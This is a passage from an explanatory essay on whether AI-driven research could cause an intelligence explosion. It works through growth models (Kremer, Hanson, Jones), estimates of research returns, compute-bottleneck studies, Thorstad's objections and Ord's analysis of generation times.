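where *α* is below 1, so income falls as more people share the land. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows until income is back at a fixed level. If *α* is two-thirds, technology that is twice as good supports eight times as many people. Kremer also assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something. Everybody can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people:

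$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = g\,p \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{1}{p}\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{g}{1-\alpha}\,p$$

The constant *g* is research productivity per person. Population therefore also grows at a percentage rate proportional to its size, which means it would become infinite in a finite time.

The data broadly agree, at least until the late twentieth century:

| Year | World population | Growth per year over the following period | Doubling time at that rate |
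|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 125,000 | 0.0003% | 230,000 years |
| 10,000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 15,000 years |
| AD 1 | 170 million | 0.056% | 1,200 years |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 280 years |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 83 years |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 34 years |

On average, each extra billion people was associated with an annual population growth rate about half a percentage point higher. But by these estimates, population did not grow between AD 200 and 400, and it fell in the fourteenth century, when the Black Death killed about a third of Europeans.

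Kremer also looked at places that could not exchange ideas. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island off from one another. If more people have more ideas, the larger regions should have developed faster, and by 1500 their ranking by technology did match their ranking by size. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.026, while the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer puts the probability of this ordering arising by chance at 1 in 120. That figure overstates the evidence, because larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. And when Kremer set the model to match the Old World, it predicted only about a sixth of the actual population density of the Americas.

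### How that growth ended

Kremer attributes the slowdown to a limit on how fast people can have children. Once technology improves faster than population can follow, people get richer. In poor societies, more income means more surviving children, but in rich ones people tend to have fewer children, partly because they spend longer in education and their time is worth more. The loop therefore lost the link from better technology to more people.

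Population growth peaked in the 1960s, soon after the doomsday paper appeared, but the total did not fall behind the paper's predicted curve for decades. Willms notes in a conference abstract, *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, that world population was still ahead of the prediction in 1994, halfway to the predicted date.

| Year | Population from the 1960 formula | Actual population |
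|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1990 | 5.1 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 11 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion |
| July 2026 | 480 billion | 8.3 billion |

The world had about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026) puts growth for the year at 0.83%, the same rate as at the start of the twentieth century, when the population was a fifth as large. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

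### A hyperbola or a series of steps

Robin Hanson reads the same history differently in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He tested how well a hyperbola and a series of exponentials fit estimates of world economic output over two million years. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10%. Three successive exponentials had an average error of 1.7%, though they had more adjustable numbers. Hanson calls them hunting, which doubled output about every 224,000 years, farming (every 909 years) and industry (every 6.3 years). Farming took over from hunting fairly abruptly, while industry has been taking over from farming much more gradually.

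Each mode was roughly 150 to 250 times faster than the one before. If another speed-up of that size followed, world output would double every one to three weeks. A new mode could grow inside the old economy for years before it much affected total output, like the AI output that triples every year in the earlier example.

A forecast based on two earlier transitions is fragile, and growth so far has not matched the model. Output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and under the model growth should have kept rising towards a doubling every six years. Instead, output now takes about 25 years to double.

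Much of the early data is guesswork, which makes it hard to choose between the hyperbola and the exponentials. Historians often filled the gaps with their own assumptions about population growth. In the online discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, by Ben Garfinkel, one modeller reports that growth since 10,000 BC fits a somewhat gentler curve than Kremer's, though it still reaches infinity in finite time. Output in 1820 was surprisingly high when the modeller fitted the curve only to data up to 1700, which suggests that the industrial revolution was a separate burst. But the modeller also points out that separate bursts do not rule out an explosion, because a series of them can look singular too if each is over a hundred times faster than the last and comes sooner.

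### Why steady progress needs more researchers

The feedback loop through population growth supplied more inventors, and modern industries have needed them. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define research productivity as a technology's percentage growth divided by the number of researchers working on it. They estimate the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing exponentially forever.

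"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity is falling almost everywhere. Moore's law continued at about the same pace from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort behind it rose 18-fold (the version published in 2020 gives the same figure). Estimates of that rise range from 8-fold to about 350-fold, depending on which companies' spending is counted. For the United States economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed somewhat, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

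Whether this means that ideas are getting harder to find depends on what counts as one idea. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short blog post, asks why anyone should expect doubling an enormous number of transistors to be as easy as doubling a small one. That is a fair objection to the word "harder". Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled about 21 times, a roughly three-million-fold increase, so each researcher was adding far more transistors per year at the end than at the beginning. Bloom and colleagues say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper. But percentage growth is the right measure for an explosion, which requires the growth rate to rise. With a fixed number of researchers, Moore's law would have slowed, even though the researchers' computers kept getting better.

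### When the researchers are part of the output

People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that human researchers were the slow input in all of these loops. Lathes and chips did not produce the engineers who designed better ones. Population growth did produce more inventors, but each one took about twenty years to raise and educate. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that an economy limited by human fertility could hardly double much faster than every 10 to 20 years, and that machines able to substitute for human labour might remove this limit.

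Scott Alexander's *1960* (2019) argues that hyperbolic growth ended when population growth slowed, and that AI might restore the feedback loop behind it by turning money into researchers. Similarly, Tom Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that the models of ideas and population that describe the distant past imply that AI could push economic growth above 30% a year.

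Cunningham and colleagues treat AI's contribution to research as a second feedback loop. Most technologies already have one, in which past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder to find, and the strengths of the two loops add together.

Kremer's figures show how much such a loop can matter. In a more general version of his model, which allows for discoveries getting harder, growth accelerates only if a 1% improvement in technology raises the output of new ideas by more than 1%. If population stays fixed, the improvement raises it by only about 0.4%. Under Malthusian conditions, the improvement also supports 3% more people, whose ideas add another 3.6%, for a total of 4%.

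Moore's law gives a similar result. Suppose chip researchers had themselves been programs running on chips, and their number had doubled with every doubling of the transistor count. By 2014 there would have been about three million times as many researchers, although an 18-fold increase was enough to maintain the pace. Progress would almost certainly have accelerated. But the calculation overstates how much the extra researchers would help, because millions of them would duplicate much of one another's work, and they would also need factories and experiments, which would not increase automatically.

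The lack of runaway progress from lathes, chips and compilers is therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion once AI can do all of the research. It is more relevant while AI does only some of it. Software has taken over one chip design task after another for fifty years, yet chip designers have still needed more people to keep up the same pace.

The history of population also shows the risk of extrapolation. Growth accelerated for thousands of years, until people who could afford more children began to have fewer. Nobody could have predicted that change from von Foerster's curve. Progress in an AI feedback loop could likewise accelerate for years before one step in the loop stopped driving the next.

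## Whether each improvement makes the next one come faster

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a self-improving AI would either level off or explode. The argument depends on how quickly returns diminish. A gradual takeoff would need returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely and compared to flying through a keyhole.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by the research group Forethought, uses an example to show how progress could either speed up or slow down. Suppose a company has a fixed amount of compute, enough to run one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months, its two papers have doubled efficiency, so the same computers can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and if the one after that takes 18 papers, the four AIs need four and a half months. In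 this case, progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling.

Now suppose each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last. The two AIs need three papers, which takes them a month and a half, and every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. All the doublings together take less than eight months, however many there are. Doublings get faster only if each takes less than twice as many papers as the last. If each takes exactly twice as many, they all take the same time, because there are also twice as many AIs to write the papers.

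### The growth equation

The standard equation for this comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for research in general. With *A* for algorithmic efficiency and *R* for research effort, it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = a\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

where *a* is a constant. The exponent *λ* allows for duplicated work. If it is 0.6, twice as many researchers produce only about 52% more. The exponent *β* measures how quickly research gets harder. If it is 0, a fixed number of researchers improve efficiency by the same percentage every year. If it is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency makes the next percentage gain 41% harder to find.

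Once AI does all the research, effort depends on how many AI researchers the company can run, which is its compute multiplied by its algorithmic efficiency. With compute fixed, *R* is proportional to *A*, so

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

This is Ord's equation again, with *p* equal to 1 + *λ* − *β*. Growth accelerates when *p* is above 1, which happens when *λ* is greater than *β*, or

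$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

The returns to research, *r*, also describe research by humans. Efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate only if research effort grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. The equation then implies that efficiency doubles *r* times each time effort doubles. For Moore's law, *r* was about 5, since transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times. Chip progress did not become explosive, because transistors do no research. People can estimate *r* for AI in the same way, before AI does any of the research.

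Writers use *r* for different quantities. Forethought counts doublings of "software" rather than of efficiency, and it treats a gain in capability as a doubling if the gain is as useful as running twice as many copies. A later Forethought simulation also multiplies *λ* by the share of progress that comes from researchers rather than from compute, which makes *r* smaller. Other economists write the same condition as a sum, without using *r*.

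Even an agreed value of *r* would not settle how fast things happen. Each doubling takes

$$2^{\beta-\lambda} = 2^{\lambda\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

times as long as the one before. When *r* is 3, that makes each doubling 37% shorter if researchers never duplicate one another's work (*λ* = 1), 24% shorter if *λ* is 0.6, and only 13% shorter if it is 0.3.

### Either side of the threshold

Suppose *λ* is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient.

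| *β* | *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.86 | 7% longer | 11 months | 84 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | The same | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 3 months | 45 months |
| 0.3 | 2 | 19% shorter | 4 weeks | 28 months |
| 0 | Infinite | 34% shorter | 4 days | 17 months |

Yudkowsky is right that steady exponential growth requires an exact balance. It happens only in the second row, where *β* equals *λ*, and nothing in the equation makes that likely. But the rows on either side are similar for the first few years. Efficiency rises 32-fold in 26 months if *β* is 0.5, where growth is singular, and in 35 months if *β* is 0.7, where growth is fading. Somebody living through those years might have trouble telling which was happening.

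So passing the threshold does not remove the intermediate stages. With *β* at 0.5, it would take nearly four years to get from the starting point to AI a thousand times as efficient, and almost four more before the equation gave infinite efficiency. On Solomonoff's curve, every doubling takes half as long as the last. That requires *λ* to exceed *β* by 1, which would mean no duplicated work and no increase in difficulty.

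The length of the first doubling matters at least as much. If AI researchers sped up progress eightfold on the day they took over, every time in the table would be one-eighth as long, and the 45 months would become less than six. Below the threshold, each doubling takes longer than the last, but progress can still carry AI well past the human level if the first doubling is short. In Forethought's example, *r* is only 0.7 but the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software still improves about 30-fold within a year. Forethought compares this very roughly with the present annual improvement in the best AI systems from all sources.

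Yudkowsky's choice between fizzling and exploding also leaves out the case where *r* changes. At the ceiling, more research achieves nothing and *r* must be zero, so a loop could accelerate for a while and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. For example, if the low-level code that runs on AI chips is already 50% efficient, AI can double its efficiency only once. Forethought suggests that people might even hold progress near the balance by tightening restrictions on research whenever progress seemed too fast and loosening them whenever it seemed too slow, as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic.

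Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a number much like the multiplication factor in Fermi's pile. It is how much an improvement boosts later research, divided by how much harder the improvement makes further progress. A loop with a value above 1 amplifies small gains. The value does not depend on how fast research is going, so a rich company can make rapid progress with a value below 1, and a loop just above 1 may at first look like ordinary progress.

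Burtsev also shows that several companies can pass the threshold of 1 together when none has passed it alone. For example, if each of two companies gets 0.7 from its own improvements and 0.4 from the other's, the pair reaches 1.1.

### Estimates of *r*

In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, the research group introduced new estimates of the returns to research. Forethought collected these and added a rough one of its own for algorithms in general:

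| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Learning to play video games from less data | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Computer vision has the best data. The compute needed to train an image recogniser to a given standard halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and Epoch AI compared this with growth in the number of researchers. Even so, the 90% range for its estimate runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general comes from dividing a 28% annual gain in efficiency by a 7% annual increase in American programmers and computer science graduates, which is a very crude way to count researchers.

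Forethought raises these estimates to a best guess of 1 to 4, because they leave out gains in capability and improvements made after a model's main training. It then lowers the guess to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more compute every year and AI researchers on fixed hardware would not. The threshold is at the bottom of the first range and inside the second.

Both halves of the ratio are hard to measure. Counting papers about language leaves out some of the effort behind language models, which use a technique from image recognition research called residual connections. Counting one company's employees leaves out the academic research they read. If outside research has grown more slowly than the companies have, total effort has grown more slowly than their staff numbers suggest, and the true *r* is higher than an estimate based on those numbers.

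Estimates of the output vary even more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares several, whose error bars together run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Many earlier calculations used threefold. For the same growth in research effort, using tenfold instead would roughly double *r*.

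The equation also puts no limit on how much work people can do at once. Economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. With *λ* at 0.6, the equation implies that a million times as many researchers would do about eleven years of research in a day. That is implausible, because experiments take time to run and many discoveries depend on earlier ones.

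The equation also treats AI labour as interchangeable with human labour, which it currently is not. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made almost no further gains after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed.

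### A simulation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) turns these uncertain estimates into probabilities. The simulation starts when AI takes over all AI research at a company. Compute stays fixed, and each run draws four inputs at random:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of software progress when AI takes over | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
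| *r*, adjusted for the share of progress due to researchers | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of AI progress at the recent rate | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| *λ*, adjusted in the same way | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

To estimate the initial speed-up, Forethought supposes that 30 AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replace each human researcher, giving 900 times as much labour. The growth equation implies that progress would then be about 15 times as fast. Five surveyed researchers gave estimates equivalent to a speed-up of about 10 times when asked for the total, and 28 times when asked about each source of speed separately. Forethought chose a lower median estimate of 8 times, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements.

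Forethought reaches its median for *r* through a series of adjustments. It starts with 1.4 from computer vision, doubles it to allow for better capabilities, and raises it to 4 for improvements made after the main training. It then reduces the figure to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for algorithms that work only on larger hardware. Finally, it subtracts 0.5 for the progress that people will make before AI takes over the research. Each step is reasonable, but most involve considerable guesswork, and a different choice at any step could move the result across the threshold.

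The distance to the ceiling is even less certain, and Forethought calls it a massive remaining uncertainty. It guesses that training the first fully automated AI researchers will take 100 to a million times as much computation as a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime, and that AI learning could go on to become ten thousand to ten billion times as efficient as the brain's.

These are the results:

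| Progress, at the recent rate | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT. Three years' worth of progress in one year, starting from AI that already matched human researchers, would probably produce AI well above the human level in many fields. The intermediate stages would last months. Forethought does not expect 30 years of progress in a year unless AI finds a radically different approach.

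In a run with the median inputs, most of the speed comes from the eightfold boost at the start, and the feedback loop adds little. Each of the first doublings takes only about 3% less time than the one before. Progress starts to slow down when *r* falls below 1, which happens a sixth of the way to the ceiling, measured in doublings. The simulation is therefore better evidence that progress would be fast after AI takes over than that it would keep getting faster.

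### Whether compute holds up research

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas, and adding researchers does not automatically add compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) asked how easily extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written *σ*. If *σ* is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads a company to use 2% more compute per researcher.

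When *σ* is above 1, researchers can replace compute well enough that the condition for an explosion is still *r* > 1. When *σ* is exactly 1, only researchers' share of the effort counts. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models. If the other two-thirds of the effort comes from compute, *r* has to be above 3, which is more than twice the central estimate for computer vision.

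When *σ* is below 1, compute limits what any number of researchers can achieve, and an explosion requires research to get easier as it advances. Whitfill and Wu find it fairly implausible that research gets easier, because if it did, a fixed number of human researchers could have produced an explosion by themselves.

They estimated *σ* from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used so much more of it per employee that *σ* came out at 2.58. On this estimate, compute is not much of an obstacle.

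But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and those experiments have become more expensive as the runs have grown. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated *σ* at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

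The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, and the data are poor, with only 27 observations. Nobody outside the companies knew how much compute went to research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute. This in effect assumes the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong.

### A cap on the speed of progress

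Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what would follow if compute did limit progress. The speed of progress *Y* depends on compute *K* and research labour *L*:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

*Y*, *K* and *L* all start at 1. The number *ρ* is another way to express *σ*, and it is negative when *σ* is below 1. If *K* stays at 1 and *L* grows without limit, the *L* term in the formula shrinks to zero and *Y* approaches a cap of 2<sup>−1/*ρ*</sup>. One common assumption, *ρ* = −0.2, gives a cap of 2<sup>5</sup>, or about 30 times the present speed.

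| *ρ* | Speed with 900 times the labour | Speed with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 times | No cap |
| −0.1 | 17 times | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 10 times | 32 times |
| −0.4 | 4.8 times | 5.7 times |
| −1 | 2 times | 2 times |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, including one of −0.4 for American manufacturing. If AI research resembles manufacturing, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed it up less than sixfold.

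Forethought replies that the studies of other industries mostly covered cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changed by a factor of about two, while AI could change it by a factor of thousands. It adds that the studies counted extra workers but not cleverer or faster ones, and that they tended to look at effects within about a year. Over longer periods, businesses reorganise to make better use of whatever they have most of, and AI researchers who think quickly might do so within weeks.

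The most important reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much compute, a company can run twice as many experiments on similar models. This does not help if researchers need experiments near the size of the largest training runs. But Forethought argues that algorithmic progress has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the world has been able to run fewer and fewer experiments of that size because training runs have grown faster than the supply of AI compute. That is good evidence against a strict limit, although individual companies may have kept their number of large experiments fairly steady.

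Forethought concludes that *ρ* is probably between −0.2 and 0, so the cap would matter little until late in an explosion. It gives a 10–40% chance that improvements worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute will happen within a year on fixed hardware.

A cap of 30 would still allow a very fast start. If efficiency now doubles every six months, a 32-fold speed-up would cut the first doubling to about six days. But with effort at its cap, nothing would offset the increasing difficulty of research. With *β* at 0.5, each doubling would take 41% longer than the last. Ten doublings would take about 14 months, after which progress would be back at its original speed. That would be an enormous advance, but people would have longer with the later, more capable systems than with the earlier ones.

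### Algorithms that need more compute

Compute can also limit progress because some algorithms bring little benefit until developers train large models with them. According to Epoch AI, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in training runs of 10<sup>15</sup> calculations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A simple extrapolation to 10<sup>23</sup>, about the size of a large training run in recent years, gives over 20,000 times. Most of the total gain came from two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

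Much of what looked like a steady supply of new ideas may therefore have been a few old ones whose benefits grew as companies bought more chips. In that case, the usual estimates of *r* count some gains from compute as gains from research. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. If training compute is 100 and efficiency rises from 50 to 100, capability doubles. If efficiency then rises to a million, capability does not change until the company gets more compute.

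The evidence for this is only suggestive. The experiments stopped at 10<sup>18</sup> calculations, so the result for large training runs is extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. Better data may also explain much of the progress, and gains from data might depend less on scale. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because companies kept scaling up. AI researchers with a fixed amount of compute would have good reason to look for algorithms that don't depend on scaling up.

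The Epoch AI article says these results make a software-driven explosion less likely, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold gain in a year at around 15%. That figure falls within Forethought's 10–40% range, so the two disagree less than their general outlooks suggest.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth could keep accelerating long enough to leave humans far behind. He points out that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow part of a process can hold up the rest, and that physical resources eventually run out. In the growth model, these objections correspond to *β*, the limits on compute, and the ceiling, respectively. All three obstacles are real, but how much they matter depends on their size. Harder research prevents acceleration only if *β* exceeds *λ*, and a ceiling prevents an explosion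 only if it is close.

Thorstad also argues that the claim is extraordinary and needs correspondingly strong evidence. Estimates of *r* that fall on both sides of 1 do not meet that standard, but they do not show that an explosion is unlikely either. Forethought considers it probable that several years' progress will be compressed into one, which is a much weaker claim than the one Thorstad disputes.

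His remaining objection is that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance. In chess, for example, each doubling of a program's speed adds a similar number of Elo points. But whether a gain looks linear depends on the scale used to measure it, as it does with Elo ratings. The feedback loop depends on how much more research an AI gets done when its score rises by one point.

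### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer that question with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. A model gains about 4.5 points when its training compute doubles, and they assume it gains the same when algorithmic efficiency doubles. They take *r* to be 1 because efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. Progress then accelerates only if doubling efficiency more than doubles research effort, which means that each one-point gain has to raise research effort by about 15%.

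For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Under these assumptions, Anthropic would have passed the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The actual gain seems to have been smaller than 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI saved engineers any time. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to 9% per point, while 15% per point would have produced a roughly tenfold gain.

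The comparison between 9% and 15% rests on several assumptions:

- Algorithmic efficiency triples every year. If it rises tenfold, as Epoch AI's author thinks, while research effort still triples, *r* is about 2 and the threshold falls to about 7%, which is below the 9%.
- Research effort also triples every year. This leaves out growth in the compute that runs AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting this would make effort grow faster, which would lower *r* and raise the threshold.
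- Better algorithms improve a model exactly as extra compute does, at every scale. The results of Gundlach and colleagues suggest otherwise.
- Human researchers, AI researchers and experiments all add to a single quantity of research effort, with the same diminishing returns.
- Compute does not grow. In reality, AI companies can spend their revenue on more chips, which would strengthen the loop.
- The survey answers describe the productivity of research as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and a gain in engineering does not speed up experiments by the same amount.
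- Every point adds the same percentage. Cunningham and colleagues doubt this themselves, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The 9% is an average over about a year and a half of models, so the most recent points may have added more.

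## How long one round of improvement takes

In the growth equation, every improvement starts helping with research as soon as somebody finds it. In practice, an AI company has to build the improved system, usually by training a new model, before that system can do any research. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time, after the epidemiologists' term for the time between one infection and the infections it causes. He argues that it largely determines how explosive growth can become. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of recursive self-improvement, also lists time per generation, resources and self-reinforcing progress in research among the things that sustained acceleration depends on.

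Smooth equations work well when each round of improvement is very short. If a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the feedback gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, which hardly anybody notices. A round of AI development can take months or years, so smooth equations may describe it less well.

### Growth in rounds

Suppose capability starts at 1 and grows each year by its own square. If it grows continuously, it becomes infinite after one year. If the gain arrives only at the end of each year-long round, capability is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and over 3 million after five. After ten years it is a number with 209 digits. This growth is faster than any exponential, but it never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date and each round adds a finite amount. The same is true if the rounds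 get shorter but never shorter than some minimum, even one second.

So singular growth requires the rounds to shrink towards zero, and to do so quickly. Ord proves a theorem about how quickly. If *T*ₙ is the length of the *n*th round and Δ*A*ₙ is the gain in capability from it, growth is singular exactly when

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} T_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \Delta A_n = \infty$$

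The first condition means that infinitely many rounds fit before some date. The second means that the gains from those rounds add up to more than any finite amount. Doing better on one condition cannot make up for failing the other, as two of Ord's examples show:

- The rounds take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, and each one multiplies capability *A* by 2<sup>*A*</sup>. The gains are enormous, but the total time has no limit. About 12,000 rounds fit into the first ten years, and capability is still finite after all of them.
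- The *n*th round takes 1/*n*<sup>1.01</sup> years and adds only 1/*n* to capability, so each gain is smaller than the last. The rounds add up to about 101 years, while the gains add up to infinity. Capability therefore becomes infinite after 101 years.

The thousandth round lasts 8.8 hours in the first example and 8.2 hours in the second. Nobody could tell from measurements of real AI development which of the two cases it matched.

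### Solomonoff's model with a minimum round time

Solomonoff's curve, on which each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the last, satisfies both conditions. In Ord's version the first doubling takes two years, so all of them together take

$$2 + 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \cdots = 4\ \text{years}$$

Solomonoff used a more detailed model in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). He assumed that human researchers double computing power per dollar every four years, that people spend a fixed sum each year on adding AIs to do research, and that the rate of progress is proportional to the total number of researchers. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research ability as the whole human computer science community, the equations reach infinity in under five years. With a tenth of that spending, they take about 11 years, and with a hundredth,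 about 21.

Solomonoff didn't take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations have stopped being valid, and pointed out that cheaper computing had so far depended on radically new technologies, such as the transistor. He did think the research community would very likely grow a hundredfold within those 11 years. He compared the effect to a single year that brought relativity, cars, aircraft, nuclear weapons and computers.

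Faster designers cannot shorten every part of a round, because a factory still needs time to make the chips. This table uses the series above but sets a minimum length for each round.

| Shortest possible round | Computer speed after 4 years, compared with the start | Growth after that |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite | |
| 1 day | 2,048 times | About a billionfold a month |
| 1 month | 64 times | About 4,000-fold a year |
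| 3 months | 32 times | 16-fold a year |
| 1 year | 8 times | Twofold a year |

If a round of improvement has any minimum length, growth can't reach infinity in finite time and eventually becomes exponential. But exponential growth could still mean a billionfold increase every month, so the length of the shortest round matters far more to people living through it than whether growth reaches infinity.

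### Between exponential and singular growth

Some growth outruns every exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. The simplest smooth equation for it is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\log A$$

Here the logarithm of *A* grows at a rate proportional to itself, so the number of digits in *A* doubles at regular intervals. *A* therefore grows as an exponential of an exponential, but it is finite at all times.

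A small change to the equation, squaring the logarithmic term, makes *A* reach infinity in a finite time again. The roboticist Hans Moravec tried this in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), after adding 1 to the logarithm so that growth could start from *A* = 1.

| Time | *dA/dt* = *A* | *dA/dt* = *A*(1 + log *A*) | *dA/dt* = *A*(1 + log *A*)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
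| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 8,100 |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 5.4 | 10<sup>43</sup> |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.6 | Infinite |
| 3 | 20 | 190 million | |
| 5 | 148 | 10<sup>64</sup> | |

Ord suggests that *A* log *A* might arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the number grows, because they learn from one another's work. If each researcher's productivity rises with the logarithm of the number, total progress is proportional to *A* log *A*. Still, this kind of growth occupies a very narrow band among smooth equations, since even an exponent of 1.001 in the usual growth equation gives singular growth.

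Improvement in rounds greatly widens the range of growth that is faster than exponential but never singular, meaning that it never reaches infinity in a finite time. If every round takes at least some minimum time, all growth faster than exponential falls in this range, and Ord therefore considers it the default for recursive self-improvement. Rising growth rates are therefore not a sign of an approaching infinity. Some measure of AI could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on forever without becoming singular.

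### Four phases

Ord doubts that generation time could get anywhere near zero, but he does expect AI to shorten it considerably. If each round also improves capability by the same factor, the explosion has four phases:

1. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work. The rounds get shorter, so the growth rate rises.
3. The rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, at a much faster machine pace.
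4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off, as on an S-curve.

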